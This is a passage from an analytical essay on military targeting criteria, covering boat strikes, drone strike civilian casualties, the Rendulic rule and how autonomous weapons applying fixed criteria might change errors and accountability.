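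The inspector general is examining whether the strikes followed the military's six-phase targeting process. BTPM's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026) notes that the review does not cover their legality. Such a review can reveal a skipped step, but it might not reveal that a criterion, even when staff applied it correctly, also fit people who were not smugglers.

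The law gives commanders little reason to look for errors after an attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains the Rendulic rule, from a trial after the Second World War, under which commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This is fair to someone who has to act quickly, but if nobody investigates the first 50 strikes, the error rate is not available to the commander who orders the 51st. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target limits the use of ignorance as an excuse, though it does not clearly require an army to measure how well its targeting criteria have worked.

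### What would change if a weapon applied the criterion alone

A weapon programmed to attack whatever matched one of these criteria would do so even when a person might have held back because of something the criterion leaves out. If Rubio is right that the military has abandoned strikes because of doubt, some of that doubt may have concerned details that no rule mentioned, such as a boat riding too high in the water to be heavily loaded. Nobody can say how much protection would be lost by removing human judgment without knowing how many strikes people abandoned and what those boats were carrying.

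Autonomous weapons would probably also make records of the dead less accurate. A weapon's log would list every target as a match for the profile, including those attacked by mistake. An army that already counts the people it kills as members of the enemy group could easily take these matches as proof. Mistakes would also accumulate faster, because a single software update could widen the target criterion for every weapon, while human staff need time to work through a longer list.

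A fixed, recorded criterion would help with other failings. The crew in Kabul had no written statement of what the driver would have to do to show he was innocent, so nothing he did counted in his favour. Staff who had to write a rule for a machine would have to decide this beforehand. They could also test the rule on a week of recorded traffic and count how many other white Corollas matched it. If 200 did, they would know before anyone fired that the rule was useless. A human crew's impression of suspicious behaviour is much harder to test.

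Recording would also show who widened a category and when. If Lavender worked as the officers say, investigators could use a log of its cut-off score to see on which days commanders lowered it. Commanders could still lower the score, and they could keep the log secret.

People also apply the same criterion differently at different times. In the first boat strike, in September 2025, two men survived and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The White House said the second strike was in self-defence, to ensure that the boat was destroyed. After a strike in June 2026 also left two survivors, Southern Command notified the Coast Guard so that it could search for them. Under a rule against firing on wrecks, all four men would have been treated alike. A weapon without such a rule might attack every wreck with enough of the boat left to match its target profile.

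### The case for tight criteria

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes firing only at people visibly taking part in the fighting, a narrower rule than any of these campaigns followed. The people meeting in Datta Khel were not attacking anyone, and neither was Ahmadi. These cases therefore don't show that strikes on members of an armed group must be indiscriminate. The article holds the commander who chose the criterion responsible for the result, whether a person or a machine applied it, because the machine only carries out a process that somebody else set.

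Some evidence suggests that stricter standards reduce mistakes. In May 2013 President Barack Obama approved a policy for strikes outside war zones that required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled reports of drone strikes, recorded at least 52 civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2011 and no more than four in 2013. Strikes also fell, from 75 to 27, but civilian deaths fell by a much larger proportion. Much of the improvement came before the new policy, so the policy cannot explain all of it, and press reports of deaths in the tribal areas were incomplete.

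In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA did not know who was in the compound, but after hundreds of hours of surveillance it believed that no civilians were there. According to press reports, it expected four bodies, but drone video after the strike showed people removing six. The mismatch gave the agency a reason to investigate. Under a criterion that counts any man in the compound as a militant, there would have been no expected number to check, and the strike would have been recorded as killing six militants.
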